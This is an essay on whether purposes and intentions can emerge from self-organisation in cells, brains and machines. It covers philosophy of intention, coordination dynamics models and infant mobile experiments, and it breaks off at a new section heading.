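# Whether purposes can arise from parts that have none: intention as self-organisation in cells, brains and machines

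## The question and the argument

People act for purposes. Someone who reaches for a glass of water is trying to drink, and the action succeeds if the water gets to their mouth. The arm moves because muscle fibres shorten, and the fibres shorten because nerve cells release a chemical onto them. None of these cells is trying to drink, yet a person seems to consist only of such cells and their interactions.

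Philosophers and biologists disagree about what follows. Some think purposes come from the way the cells work together, without a planner, and that a machine organised in the right way could also have purposes, perhaps without having a point of view. Others hold that only a living thing, or only a conscious one, can have purposes of its own. Still others think that talk of purposes is a way of describing behaviour and doesn't refer to anything beyond it. "Intentionality", "intention" and "purpose" mean different things, and the dispute is hard to follow if they are confused.

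### Intentionality, intention and purpose

Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief can be about the weather. The philosopher Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern discussion in 1874. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry, he wrote that every mental phenomenon "includes something as object within itself", so that in love something is loved and in desire something is desired. The object need not exist. A thirsty person can want a glass that a waiter has already taken away, whereas kicking a glass requires one to be there. Brentano thought that all mental states have intentionality and that nothing else does. Philosophers still dispute both claims.

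An intention is a commitment to do something, which guides and sustains action. Like beliefs, hopes and fears, it has intentionality, which means that it is about something, in this case the thing to be done. An example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe shows how intentions differ from beliefs. A customer shops from a list while a detective follows and writes down what goes into the basket. If the basket doesn't match the customer's list, the mistake is in the shopping, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in the list. A belief is like the detective's list, so the belief that a glass is full is false if the glass is empty. An intention is like the customer's list, so if someone reaches for the glass and misses, the mistake is in the movement and not in the intention.

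Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Someone asked "Why are you reaching over there?" might answer "To have a drink." The question does not apply if the person replies "I did not know I was doing that", or if the movement was a spasm, but it does apply if the reply is "For no particular reason". It is difficult to specify the relevant sense of "Why?", since "Because I was startled" also explains why somebody knocked over a cup. Anscombe spent several sections separating such causes from reasons for acting.

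Later philosophers added detail that matters for any attempt to find intentions in a brain or a machine. Michael Bratman stressed that intending something involves commitment, which is more than wanting it most. John Searle distinguished the intention someone forms beforehand from the intention in the action itself, because people often wave or scratch without having planned to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* (2009) reports that most theorists now treat intention as a mental state that explains action. On one such account, the state is a representation that guides and controls what it represents. Anscombe argued instead that the word "intentional" belongs to a form of description of events and does not name an extra feature present when an action happens. If she was right, it is a mistake to look for the moment when cells produce an inner item called an intention,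 and the thing to explain is how a creature's activity comes to fit that form of description.

A purpose, or goal, is the outcome by which a system's activity succeeds or fails. A boulder that comes to rest against a tree has not failed to reach the valley, because it has no goal. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, treat the possibility of doing well or badly as characteristic of intentional behaviour, but things without intentions can also succeed or fail. A thermostat set to 20 degrees has failed if the room stays at 15, though it has no obvious beliefs about the room and has made no commitment. A heart that stops pumping has also failed, though it is not about anything in the way a belief is.

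Many of the cases between the thermostat and the person are animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action places a spider's goal-directed activity, an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, below intentional action. The spider's walking has a purpose, but that doesn't settle whether the spider has intentions. An activity may have a purpose with no intention behind it, just as a belief has intentionality without being an intention. Showing that a machine has goals is therefore not enough to show that it intends anything.

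### Whose purpose it is

The thermostat has its target because somebody turned the dial. Philosophers first distinguished original from derived intentionality to explain meaning. The sentences in a book are about things, but, on the usual account, only because writers and readers interpret them. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intentionality as the mark of the mental* calls the sentences' intentionality derived and that of the interpreting minds original. Similarly, a purpose is original if it belongs to the system itself, and derived if it comes from a designer, a user or an interpreter. Ball (2023) applies this distinction to robots in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, a survey of theories of biological agency, writing that programming gives a robot only a kind of pseudo-agency because the designer imposes the goal.

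An observer can attribute a purpose to something that no designer gave one. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (beim Graben, 2018) describes an experiment at Argonne National Laboratory in which the physicists Alexey Snezhko and Igor Aranson floated tiny nickel spheres on water and applied an alternating magnetic field. The spheres gathered into chains, and the chains into snake-like structures that pumped water from both ends. When a plastic bead lodged at one end of a snake and blocked the flow, the snake began to swim erratically, picking up loose spheres and speeding up as it grew. Onlookers said that it hunted. Physicists can explain all of this behaviour with mechanics, electrodynamics and the equations of fluid flow, and the purpose seems to have been supplied by the onlookers. They had adopted what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means predicting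 a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

A purpose can have an outside cause without being derived. A woman whose father pushed her into taking up the violin may now want to play well, and that wish is her own. Evolution, parents and schools help cause most of what people want. Anyone who says that a machine's goals are merely derived therefore needs a reason other than that engineers caused them.

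### What a personal perspective might be

The argument about machines depends on whether purposes require a personal perspective, meaning a point of view that belongs to the system. Writers use such phrases to mean at least three different things.

One is conscious experience. A creature has it if, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is something "it is like" to be that creature. Thirst, for example, feels a certain way to the person who reaches for the glass.

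Another is that things matter to the system. On a view that goes back to the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, a living thing has to keep itself going, and its surroundings take on meaning according to how they affect that task. *Toward aitiopoietic cognition* calls this sense-making, the turning of neutral stimuli into distinctions relevant to continued existence. Sugar would then matter to a bacterium in a way it cannot matter to a pebble, whether or not the bacterium feels anything.

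A perspective may also be a system's representation of itself. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger explains the first-person point of view by a self-model that the subject does not recognise as a model. *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?* (Schlicht, 2018) makes clear that he is concerned with conscious self-models. Self-representation alone requires much less. A robot vacuum cleaner that marks its own position on a map of the flat represents itself, but nobody supposes that it feels dust or that a dirty carpet is bad for it. A newborn in pain, by contrast, very probably has experience but not much of a self-model. Evidence that a machine lacks a perspective in one of these senses need not be evidence that it lacks one in the others.

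### The argument in seven steps

The following argument is reconstructed from claims that several writers make separately. None of them states it in this form, and some would accept only part of it.

1. People have purposes of their own.
2. A person consists wholly of cells and their interactions, and the cells lack those purposes.
3. What the person has in addition to the cells is only their organisation.
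4. So purposes can arise from the organisation of parts that lack them.
5. An engineered system could have the relevant organisation.
6. That organisation does not require a personal perspective.
7. So an engineered system without a personal perspective could have purposes.

René Descartes would have rejected step 2, since he credited human agency to an immortal soul. Few biologists now agree with him. A more common objection is that if everything in an organism happens because of what its molecules do, and molecules have no purposes, then the purposes of the whole must be an illusion. Ball replies that molecules have no emotions or consciousness either, and nobody dismisses those as illusions. This shows that a property missing from the parts may still be present in the whole, but not that purposes are such a property. Ball relies on step 1 for that, and a reader who thinks of human purposes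 as a convenient description will not accept step 1 in the sense Ball needs.

Step 3 may be more contentious than it looks. According to an influential theory of biological function developed by Ruth Millikan and others, an organ's function is what selection favoured it for, not simply what it is disposed to do. On this theory, a heart that formed by chance would have no function, even if it matched a real one molecule for molecule. If purposes depend on history in the same way, a system's organisation at a given moment does not determine them, and "organisation" in step 3 must include the system's history.

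The largest gap lies between steps 4 and 5. The existence of people shows that some organisation of living cells goes with purposes, but it does not show that the same organisation could exist in other materials, or even which of its features are relevant. The French biophysicist and philosopher Henri Atlan discusses this difficulty in *Projet et signification dans des réseaux d'automates* (Atlan 1993). He says the obvious answer to whether a machine can have intentionality is yes, because we are such machines ourselves, but he calls this answer trivial. If we are asked which kinds of machine are capable of it, we can so far say only "those whose biochemistry would let them evolve brains like ours", which is circular.

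### Atlan's machines

Atlan's own solution called for a machine whose task nobody imposes from outside. He looked for it in self-organisation, in which parts interact to form a pattern that no plan or controller specifies, and he distinguished degrees of it. A neural network that learns to read handwritten letters organises itself in a weak sense. No programmer writes the connections that pick out an "A", but the builder decides that the network should recognise letters and judges it by that standard. A machine organises itself in the strong sense when the task itself emerges as the machine runs.

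His example of the strong kind is a network of a few hundred simple units. Each unit is on or off, and sets its next state by applying a randomly assigned logical rule to signals from two neighbours. After some tens of steps the network usually settles into an attractor, a pattern of activity to which it returns after small disturbances. In this pattern some units hold still and others blink in a short cycle. Atlan and his colleagues then forced a sequence of ones and zeros onto one unit. Most sequences disrupted the pattern, but certain ones made a blinking unit elsewhere stop. Those sequences shared a loose template, with some positions fixed and the rest free to be one or zero, so the network was responding to a class of inputs that nobody had chosen.

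The result is striking, but Atlan concedes that "the network recognises patterns" is an interpretation by an observer who projects familiar pattern-recognising machines onto it. The purpose is still derived, though it now comes from an observer instead of an engineer. In his view, the network lacks the ability to observe itself, and he proposes a mechanism for what that ability would add.

If an ape happens to change the shape of a bone and finds that it can now dig a hole with it, its brain stores the whole series of states, from the first movement to the effect. Later, the sight of a hole calls up by association the state in which the bone had its new shape, along with the states that led to it. The ape can then use the series as a procedure for making a digging tool. A past effect thus becomes a present cause without any future event acting backward in time, because memory holds the end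 of the sequence together with its beginning. Atlan suggests that if the brain also remembers storing procedures, it could develop an awareness of having projects in general. On this account, consciousness is mainly memory, and it follows the unconscious processes that produce anything new rather than being their source.

The model explains how an outcome can set off the steps that once led to it, but it is less clear whether it explains purpose. Association brings back the hole as the last item in a sequence. A goal also sets a standard that the sequence can fail to meet, and an intention keeps a person trying when the first attempt goes wrong. Recalling a procedure does not by itself provide that standard or that persistence. Atlan also admitted that nobody knew how to build a self-observing network. He thought a full model would need a further capacity to give unforeseen events new meanings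 without limit, which he could describe only as a research project.

Others took up parts of the programme. A conference paper, *Dynamic Models for Intention (Goal-Directedness) Are Required by Truly Intelligent Robots* (2005), proposed the brain's dynamics as a model for machines that create and pursue their own goals. Atlan and Yoram Louzoun presented a "non-mentalist model of intentional actions" in *The emergence of goals in a self-organizing network* (2007). In *Emergence of Intentional Procedures in Self-Organizing Neural Networks* (2010), they asked under what conditions a network could set up its goals as well as achieve them. Teixeira, in *Brain and Behavioral Functions*, derives the intentionality of mental states from biological functions that support self-organised action. Levin and Resnik give the broadest recent statement in *Mind Everywhere* (2026), where they look for what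 active agents have in common, whatever they are made of and whether they evolved or were built.

### Two ambiguities

Step 2 may mean that cells lack the person's purposes, or that they lack purposes of any kind. Hardly anyone would dispute the first, since no neuron wants a glass of water. Biologists still debate the second, and some researchers credit even bacteria with goals. If they are right, the human case shows only that purposes of one sort can come from parts with purposes of another sort, as a committee's aims come from members who already have aims. It would then give an engineer little reason to think that purposes can come from transistors, which have none.

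A defender can preserve the conclusion in step 4 by restating step 2 in terms of molecules, to which almost nobody attributes purposes. But the organisation that leads from molecules to a person includes whatever makes a cell alive. Someone who believes that only living things have purposes of their own can therefore accept steps 1 to 4 and reject step 5 for any machine that is not alive in the relevant respects.

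The word "require" in step 6 is ambiguous. Step 6 may describe a system that begins without a perspective and may acquire one as its purposes form, much as a human embryo begins with no experiences or picture of itself and becomes a person who has both. Or it may describe a system that has purposes and never gains a perspective. Step 7 as it stands follows only from the second reading. The first implies only that engineers need not put a perspective in at the start, and the system may still need to have one by the time it has purposes.

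Much of the support is for the weaker reading. Ball quotes Aristotle's remark that it is absurd to deny purpose merely because we do not see the agent deliberating, but a creature can have a perspective without deliberating. Atlan's account puts unconscious self-organisation before consciousness, the order in which they appear in an embryo. It also makes self-observation a condition of having projects. So even if his model works, it counts against a perspective as the starting point only if "perspective" means conscious experience. If the word means self-representation, the model supports starting from one. No one can test step 6 without knowing which sense of "perspective" it uses.

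## Self-organisation, and how an infant discovers that it can act

Atlan's networks settled into patterns that nobody had designed. Something similar happens in a shallow pan of oil on a stove. At low heat, the oil stays still and heat passes upward through it. Once the bottom is hotter than the top by a certain amount, the oil begins to turn over in regular convection rolls, rising along one side of each roll and sinking along the other. The person at the stove controls only the heat, and no molecule contains a plan of the rolls. They form because warm oil is lighter than cool oil, and because oil that rises in one place has to sink in another.

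The temperature difference is a control parameter, a quantity that drives a system from one state to another without specifying the pattern. The speed at which the rolls turn is a collective variable, which describes the pattern as a whole. A phase transition is an abrupt change in the kind of pattern, and in the pan it happens at the temperature difference where rolls first form in the still oil. Near that point, small accidents can have large effects. Which way a roll turns, for example, may depend on a slight movement in the oil as the roll starts.

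Self-organised patterns need not have a purpose. Convection rolls carry heat upward faster than still oil does, and one could call that their job, but a layer of oil that stays still has not failed at anything. J. A. Scott Kelso, a neuroscientist at Florida Atlantic University, has tried since the 1980s to explain how patterns of this kind could give rise to creatures that act for ends, starting with studies of finger movements.

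### Two moving fingers

At a comfortable pace, most people can wag their two index fingers from side to side either in phase, moving them towards each other and then apart, or in anti-phase, moving them in parallel like windscreen wipers. If they start in anti-phase and speed up, many reach a pace at which their fingers switch to the in-phase pattern without their deciding to switch. People who start in phase stay in phase as they speed up.

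The collective variable here is the relative phase φ, the difference between the two fingers' positions in their cycles. It is 0 when they move in phase and π radians (180 degrees) when they move in anti-phase. The control parameter is the pace. Hermann Haken, Kelso and Herbert Bunz published a model of the switch in 1985, and the encyclopedia article *Movement Coordination* (2009) describes it as probably the most thoroughly tested quantitative model of human movement. In the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model, φ behaves like a ball rolling downhill on a landscape whose height is

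V(φ) = −a cos φ − b cos 2φ

where a and b are positive numbers. The ball moves in the direction of the downward slope, so that dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ, the form that *Beyond the blank slate* (2012) uses in a study of how people learn new patterns. A valley in the landscape is an attractor. A hilltop is a place where the ball can balance, but the slightest push sends it away.

The slope of V is zero at both φ = 0 and φ = π. Each point is the bottom of a valley if the second derivative of V, a cos φ + 4b cos 2φ, is positive there, and the top of a hill if it is negative. At φ = 0 the second derivative is a + 4b, so the in-phase pattern always sits in a valley. At φ = π it is 4b − a, so the anti-phase pattern sits in a valley only if b/a is greater than 1/4.

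The ratio b/a falls as the fingers speed up. Suppose a = 1. With b = 0.5, the curvature at π is 1 and the anti-phase pattern is stable. It is less stable than the in-phase pattern, because the ball has to climb only 0.25 to leave the anti-phase valley, compared with 2.25 to leave the in-phase valley. With b = 0.2, the curvature at π is −0.2, so the anti-phase valley has become a hilltop and the ball rolls down to φ = 0. If the person then slows down and b returns to 0.5, the fingers stay in phase, because the ball is already in the in-phase valley.

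The model also predicts two changes just before a switch. Random disturbances constantly push the ball about. As the anti-phase valley flattens, a push of the same size moves the ball further, and the ball takes longer to roll back. Researchers call these effects critical fluctuations and critical slowing down, and look for them as signs that a change of pattern is self-organised.

In *Multistability and metastability* (2012) Kelso lists other systems in which the same two patterns predominate, including two people moving together, a person moving with an on-screen avatar, and a rider on a horse. These cases modestly support step 5 of the argument, that an engineered system could have the relevant organisation, because at least one form of organisation does not depend on what the parts are. That form does not yet involve purposes, since the in-phase pattern is stable in the model but nothing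 makes it the right one.

### Adding what the person intends

In the original experiments, Kelso told people not to interfere if they felt the pattern change. People who try to resist the change often can. They can also switch patterns deliberately. Kelso, Scholz and Schoner (1988) found in *Dynamics governs switching among patterns of coordination in biological movement* that the stability of the patterns also governs deliberate switching.

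Schöner and Kelso proposed representing the person's intention as an extra term in the landscape, −c cos(φ − φ₀), where φ₀ is the pattern the person means to produce and c is the strength of the intention. The term lowers the landscape at φ₀ and raises it at the opposite pattern. For someone trying to stay in anti-phase, φ₀ is π and the curvature there becomes 4b − a + c. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the curvature was −0.2 without the intention, and an intention of strength c = 0.5 raises it to 0.3. The person can now hold a pattern that would otherwise collapse. The in-phase valley remains, with its curvature reduced from 1.8 to 1.3, so the intention still has to compete with the tendency to move in phase.

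Dechaux, Sloan and Kelso (2026), in *On Intention and Fluctuations in the Coordination Dynamics of Animate Movement*, tested this version on ten people but excluded two because of poor data. A metronome sped up from 1 to 3 beats a second. Participants were asked to let the pattern change in some trials and to maintain it in others. Three of the eight never switched out of anti-phase. The other five switched at between 1.5 and 2.25 beats a second when letting the pattern change. When they tried to maintain it, three prevented the switch and two delayed it.

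When participants held on at high speeds, the relative phase varied more, even though they were trying to keep it steady. Dechaux and colleagues calculated a stability score that rises with the curvature of the valley and falls with the amount of random noise. The score averaged 1.77 just before a spontaneous switch but only 1.20 in people who held on beyond that point, a level at which the original model would predict a switch. They concluded that the intention stabilises the pattern and also adds noise. That follows within their model, but repeated slips and corrections, for which the model has no separate term, might produce the same spread. The letting-go trials also always came first, because people in a pilot study found it very hard to let go after they had practised holding on.

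These results show something about how intentions affect movement, but they don't explain where the intention comes from. The experimenter asks the participant to hold on, and the modeller sets φ₀ to π. The equations contain no process that forms the intention, and they represent the participant's understanding of the instruction only as a number, chosen by a modeller who also understands the instruction. Dechaux and colleagues grant that they cannot yet say "what intention actually is".

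They also make a bolder suggestion, that purpose and intent "simply reflect self-organization through an interaction of constraints". The constraints include the experimenter's instructions. They consider the resulting patterns directed because the patterns help to reduce an imbalance imposed from outside, as convection reduces a difference in temperature. By that standard, the rolls in the pan are directed too. Holding on is also an awkward example for the proposal, because Dechaux and colleagues describe it as keeping the system away from the stable state it would otherwise reach, so the person intends the opposite of what the physical tendencies would produce.

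### Kelso's puzzle

In *On the Self-Organizing Origins of Agency* (2016), Kelso writes that a self-organising system may look goal-directed, but its organisation does not refer to any goal. "Self-organizing systems are, it seems, selfless," he writes. The difficulty is to explain where an agent comes from if people consist of self-organising processes.

His answer starts from the psychologist Jean Piaget's observation of his son Laurent, who was nearly three months old. Piaget had connected a rattle to the boy's right arm with a string. The first shake frightened Laurent. After the second or third, he swung his right arm regularly while his left hardly moved, and Piaget concluded that the swinging was intentional.

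In 1969 Carolyn and David Rovee used a similar arrangement in an experiment. They ran a ribbon from a baby's ankle to a mobile hanging over the crib, so that kicking made the mobile move. Within minutes, babies of three to four months were kicking three or four times as often as a control group who had the same sights and sounds but couldn't affect them by kicking. Psychologists have since used the procedure to study learning and memory. They usually treated the mobile's movement as a reward that reinforces kicking, and they counted kicks without recording how the mobile moved.

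Kelso thinks this approach missed the most important part. A baby kicks spontaneously and the mobile moves. The moving mobile excites the baby, who kicks harder, which moves the mobile more. He proposes that at some point the baby suddenly realises it is making the mobile move. He regards that realisation as a phase transition in the combined system of baby and mobile, and calls it the birth of agency. On this account, no agent has to exist in advance to do the organising, because the agent appears when spontaneous movement becomes coupled to the world.

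Kelso's proposal combines two things that can occur separately. He defines agency as "action towards an end", but he says the baby acquires an awareness of being the cause. Frankfurt's spider walks towards an end, and we need not suppose that it has discovered itself as a cause. A baby might likewise kick in order to move the mobile without thinking about who is moving it, so evidence that the baby acts towards an end is not necessarily evidence that it is aware of being the cause.

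Kelso himself suspects that agency emerges before three months. He cites a study in which two-day-old infants sucked in more frequent bursts to hear their own mother's voice than to hear another woman's. If newborns already act to bring things about, the baby under the mobile may be learning one more thing it can do, rather than discovering for the first time that it can act.

### The feedback equation

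Kelso and Fuchs (2016) put the idea into mathematical form in *The coordination dynamics of mobile conjugate reinforcement*. Their model has three equations, which Fujihira and Taga (2023), in *Dynamical systems model of development of the action differentiation in early infancy*, give as follows. The letters a and c have new meanings here, and a dot stands for a rate of change:

ẍ + (γ + αx²)ẋ + (ω₀² + δx²)x = 0

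ÿ + εẏ + Ω₀²y = cx

dδ/dt = ay² − kδ

The first equation describes the baby's leg, whose position is x. With γ negative and α positive, small movements grow and large ones shrink, so the leg settles into a steady rhythm of kicking. The variable δ raises the frequency of that rhythm. The second equation describes the mobile, whose position is y. Left alone, it swings at its natural frequency Ω₀ until the damping ε brings it to rest. The number c represents the ribbon. When c is 0, the leg has no effect on the mobile.

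The third equation describes how the mobile's movement feeds back into the baby's drive to kick. Its left side, dδ/dt, is the rate at which that drive changes. The term ay² raises the drive when the mobile moves. Because y is squared, a swing to the left counts the same as a swing to the right, and a swing twice as wide counts four times as much. The number a measures how strongly the mobile's movement affects the baby, and Kelso takes it to reflect the link between the sight and sound of the mobile, the pull on the foot and the feeling of the moving leg. The term −kδ lowers the drive, and lowers it faster when the drive is higher.

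The drive stops changing when the two terms balance. Since y keeps swinging, the balance holds on average, and at that point

δ = a × (average of y²) / k

If a is 2, k is 0.5 and the average of y² is 1, the drive settles at 4. If the mobile swings twice as far, the drive settles at 16. When someone removes the ribbon, the mobile comes to rest, the first term falls to zero and the drive decays exponentially. If k is 0.5, the drive loses about 63 per cent of its value every two units of time.

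The average of y², however, depends on how fast the baby kicks. The mobile, like a child on a swing, moves furthest when the pushes match its natural rhythm. The simulations by Fujihira and Taga give the mobile a natural frequency of 2.2 and a damping of 0.5, and the limb a resting frequency of 0.6. With those values, kicks of the same size at a frequency of 2.0 would swing the mobile about 3.4 times as far as kicks at 0.6, and would add nearly twelve times as much to the drive. Faster kicking comes closer to the mobile's natural rhythm, which raises the drive and speeds up the kicking again.

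If a is small, this loop fades out and the kicking rate hardly rises. Above a critical value of a, the loop strengthens itself and the kicking rate rises until the leg and the mobile are close to resonance, where the rate levels off. This jump is the phase transition, which Kelso identifies with the baby's moment of discovery. According to *The coordination dynamics of mobile conjugate reinforcement*, whether it happens depends on the infant's attention and the mobile's inertia.

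The model shows how a sharp change in behaviour can come from a baby and a toy with no one directing it. But it assumes the baby's interest in the mobile, much as the finger model assumed the participant's intention, so it does not start from parts that lack purposes. A baby with no interest in the mobile would have an *a* close to 0 and would never reach the transition. *Enactivism and Ecological Psychology*, a philosophical commentary, suggests that this parameter lets the baby's felt movement influence the outcome. But the equations would behave the same way if *a* stood for the gain on an electronic sensor. Kelso nevertheless denies that a robot running his model would be an agent.

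The equation also makes a testable prediction. The term ay² contains no information about who moved the mobile, so if an experimenter moves it while the baby watches, the drive should rise and the baby should kick more.

### Sixteen infants

In *Meaning from movement and stillness*, Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023) laid sixteen infants aged three to four months on their backs in a crib and tracked both their feet and the mobile above them in three dimensions, a hundred times a second. Ribbons connected a sock on one foot to a sensor that controlled the mobile's motor. Larger and more forceful leg movements turned the mobile faster.

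Each infant went through four phases. In the baseline phase the mobile stayed still, and in the second an experimenter moved it at times unrelated to the infant's movements. In the third, the infant's tethered foot controlled the mobile for up to six minutes. Finally, the experimenters detached the ribbons and the mobile stayed still again. The average correlations between the speeds of the feet and the mobile were as follows.

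| Phase | Tethered foot and mobile | Other foot and mobile | Foot and foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | – | 0.49 |
| Experimenter moves the mobile | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Foot moves the mobile | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Ribbons detached | – | – | 0.45 |

An earlier preprint of the study, *On the emergence of agency* (Sloan and Kelso, 2022), gives the same correlation of 0.73 between the tethered foot and the mobile. Its text swaps the other two published values, giving 0.52 for the other foot and the mobile and 0.46 for the two feet, while its table gives 0.46 and 0.45. These discrepancies do not affect the main comparison, because the tethered foot has by far the highest correlation in every version.

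Sloan and colleagues describe the emergence of agency as a move from a less correlated state to a highly coordinated one. But much of the rise in correlation from 0.24 to 0.73 comes from the apparatus, because a motor that turns faster when the foot moves more will produce a correlation even if the baby is asleep. The researchers also calculated these figures from the first minute of each phase, when the infants were still moving little, so the correlation was already high before most of the change in behaviour that would mark a discovery.

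The amount of movement is more informative. When the experimenter moved the mobile, foot movement fell 34 per cent below baseline, the opposite of what the feedback equation predicts. It was still low, at 6.4 metres a minute, in the first minute after the infants gained control of the mobile, and reached 10.1 metres in each infant's most active minute. Part of that increase comes from the choice of minute, because an infant's most active minute cannot be less active than its first. After the ribbons came off, movement averaged 10.3 metres a minute. This figure is harder to dismiss, but every infant went through the phases in the same order and there was no comparison group, so it is difficult to rule out that they simply became restless.

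The initial drop is also evidence against a simple version of the reward theory, which predicts that a moving mobile should encourage kicking from the start. The recordings suggest that the babies froze to watch it. During tethering they typically moved for about three seconds and paused for about two. Sloan and colleagues point out that the pauses are useful to the baby, because an infant that never stopped kicking could not tell whether something else was moving the mobile. If it stops and sees the mobile stop too, it has evidence of its own influence. This is a good account of the information available to infants, but it does not show whether they use it in this way.

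### One infant's transition

Sloan and colleagues looked for the moment of discovery by finding the minute in which each infant's rate of movement rose most steeply. Among infants whose activity increased by at least 150 per cent, they found three groups. Infants whose steepest rise came early increased their rate by 281 per cent on average, those in the middle by 175 per cent and the late ones by 151 per cent. The older method of counting kicks would have put all of these infants in a single category. They suggest that the differences might one day help to identify babies at risk.

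The groups come from at most sixteen children, so they may not reappear in a larger sample. The method will also find a steepest minute in any uneven record, including one from a baby that has discovered nothing. Finding one is therefore not evidence of a sudden change, although the size of the rise can be.

The preprint and the published paper both examine one boy, infant 104, in detail. In the first minute of tethering, he alternated between moving and freezing for about three seconds each. His feet began to move more independently after about 50 seconds. He lay fairly still from 60 to 85 seconds, and at around 95 seconds his rate of movement nearly doubled. After another short pause at 170 seconds, he settled into quick, hard kicks, each turning the mobile about twice. Someone watching this could easily think he had worked out that he was moving the mobile.

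If the change was a phase transition like those in the finger experiments, infant 104's movements should have become more variable as it approached. Kelso had named such critical fluctuations in 2016 as something to look for. Infant 104's fluctuations shrank instead, which Sloan and colleagues interpret as less exploration and growing certainty. They report that fluctuations grew as expected in some of the other infants and shrank in others, a qualification that the preprint lacks. The preprint's summary claimed that agency's emergence "can be explained as" a phase transition, while the published abstract says more cautiously that it "can take the form of" one.

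The interpretation of infant 104 is plausible, but it weakens the test. If growing fluctuations are read as a sign that a transition is near and shrinking ones as a sign that the baby is becoming certain, neither result could have counted against the theory. The remaining evidence is that some infants changed abruptly, but oil in a heated pan does too, so an abrupt change alone doesn't show that an infant has realised something. Infant 120 increased her activity gradually over six minutes, and there is no obvious reason to think she understood less in the end.

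All of the evidence for awareness in this study comes from movement, and later work with machine learning has the same problem. The paper *Artificial intelligence detects awareness of functional relation with the environment* proposes using machine learning to study how infants pass from exploratory movement to intentional action. But if an algorithm finds a change in how a baby moves, someone must still decide whether the change amounts to awareness.

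### The babybot

In 2018 Lorijn Zaadnoordijk and colleagues asked how little an infant would need to know to behave like the babies in these experiments. They simulated a "babybot", whose limbs and mobile could each be in a few distinct states. Movement of the mobile acted as a reward and made the limb movement that had produced it more likely. The program contained no representation of cause and effect, but the babybot still came to move the connected limb more than the others, as real infants do.

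For Zaadnoordijk and colleagues, a sense of agency means representing one's own action as the cause of an effect. If so, an increase in kicking is not enough to show that a baby has one, even when the baby kicks more only with the leg tied to the mobile. *Making the World Behave*, a review of research with the mobile, notes that the simulations fit the older view that babies learn the kicking by reward. The simulations also count against Kelso's interpretation, because his three equations contain no representation of cause and effect either. He could reply that agency consists in the coordination between baby and world and needs no inner model of it. But he also says that the baby realises "this is me". A realisation has content that can be true or false, so it has intentionality in the previous section's sense, and neither the equations nor the babybot's rewards supply that.

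Fujihira and Taga object that a simple reward learner changes only gradually and so cannot produce an abrupt jump. They also point out that the Kelso-Fuchs model has no way of reducing movement when someone else controls the mobile. In an experiment by Hama Watanabe and colleagues, two-month-olds moved their arms more whether they or someone else controlled the mobile. Three-month-olds moved more when they controlled it themselves and less when another person did. The Kelso-Fuchs model therefore fits only the younger infants' behaviour.

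Fujihira and Taga's own model adds a variable v, which rises when limb and mobile move together and falls when they do not. The feedback term becomes (a + v)y², so v can strengthen or reverse the effect of the mobile's movement. If a second parameter, b, is negative, v settles near 0 and the baby responds in the same way whoever moves the mobile. If b is positive, v settles at √b or −√b, depending on whether limb and mobile move together. Fujihira and Taga set a to 3 and used b = 15 for three-month-olds, so v settles at about 3.9 or −3.9. The multiplier a + v is then about 6.9 when the baby controls the mobile and −0.9 when someone else does. In the second case, watching the mobile reduces movement, as it did in the sixteen infants.

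This improves the model, because it now responds to whether the baby's own movement matches the mobile's, but a match is still only a correlation. Fujihira and Taga also chose the values of b that reproduced the two age groups. They suggest that b reflects the maturing of the brain's cortex, which other studies would have to confirm. They do not claim to have explained agency completely. They say an agent must also be able to choose whether to act at a given time, which would require a further system.

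### When the ribbon comes off

In earlier experiments by Carolyn Rovee-Collier (formerly Rovee) and colleagues, some infants briefly moved more after the mobile was disconnected, then gave up. Psychologists call this brief increase an extinction burst. Neither the babybot nor Fujihira and Taga's model reproduces it. In Fujihira and Taga's simulations, movement falls as soon as the connection ends.

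The burst matters because it may be a sign of purpose. While the mobile responds, every kick succeeds, so an observer cannot tell whether the baby is trying to move it or has merely become more active. Once the ribbon is off, kicking does nothing. A baby that then tries harder behaves as though it were failing to get a result. This is the closest these experiments come to showing that the baby has its own standard of success and failure. The evidence isn't conclusive, because frustration could make an infant kick harder without any thought of the mobile. The sixteen infants in the study by Sloan and colleagues kept moving at about their peak rate after disconnection and did not clearly exceed it. Sloan and colleagues think the infants were trying to get the mobile going again, but the movement could also have been a habit that had not yet worn off.

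EEG recordings offer another kind of evidence. *From movement to action* (2020) used them to investigate whether infants of three to four and a half months build causal models of their actions. Fujihira and Taga report that, in work of this kind, disconnecting the mobile produced a brain response that occurs when something expected fails to happen. This suggests the babies had predicted that the mobile would move. But infants could predict that one event will follow another without taking themselves to be its cause. In *A match does not make a sense*, Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Hunnius question whether a match between predicted and actual results is enough to explain a sense of agency.

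Other researchers have studied eye movements instead of kicking. In *Infants in Control*, Bednarski, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent must be able to control its movements, not just respond to their effects. They tested whether 45 infants aged six to ten months controlled their eye movements flexibly. The infants saw a plain surface and could uncover a picture underneath by moving their gaze across it. They were at least two months older than the babies under the mobile, so even a clear result would not show what a three-month-old knows.

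Diprossimo, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption*, replaced the mobile with a toy monkey that repeated whatever sounds a baby made. Thirty infants of five to six months vocalised more and more over three minutes with the toy. When an experimenter secretly switched it off, their vocalising appeared to rise and then fall, as in an extinction burst, but the pattern was not statistically significant. Another 24 infants had become too upset to finish. The babies learned that the toy responded to them, but the experiment could not establish that they tried to make it respond again.

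## Autonomy: systems whose activity keeps them in existence

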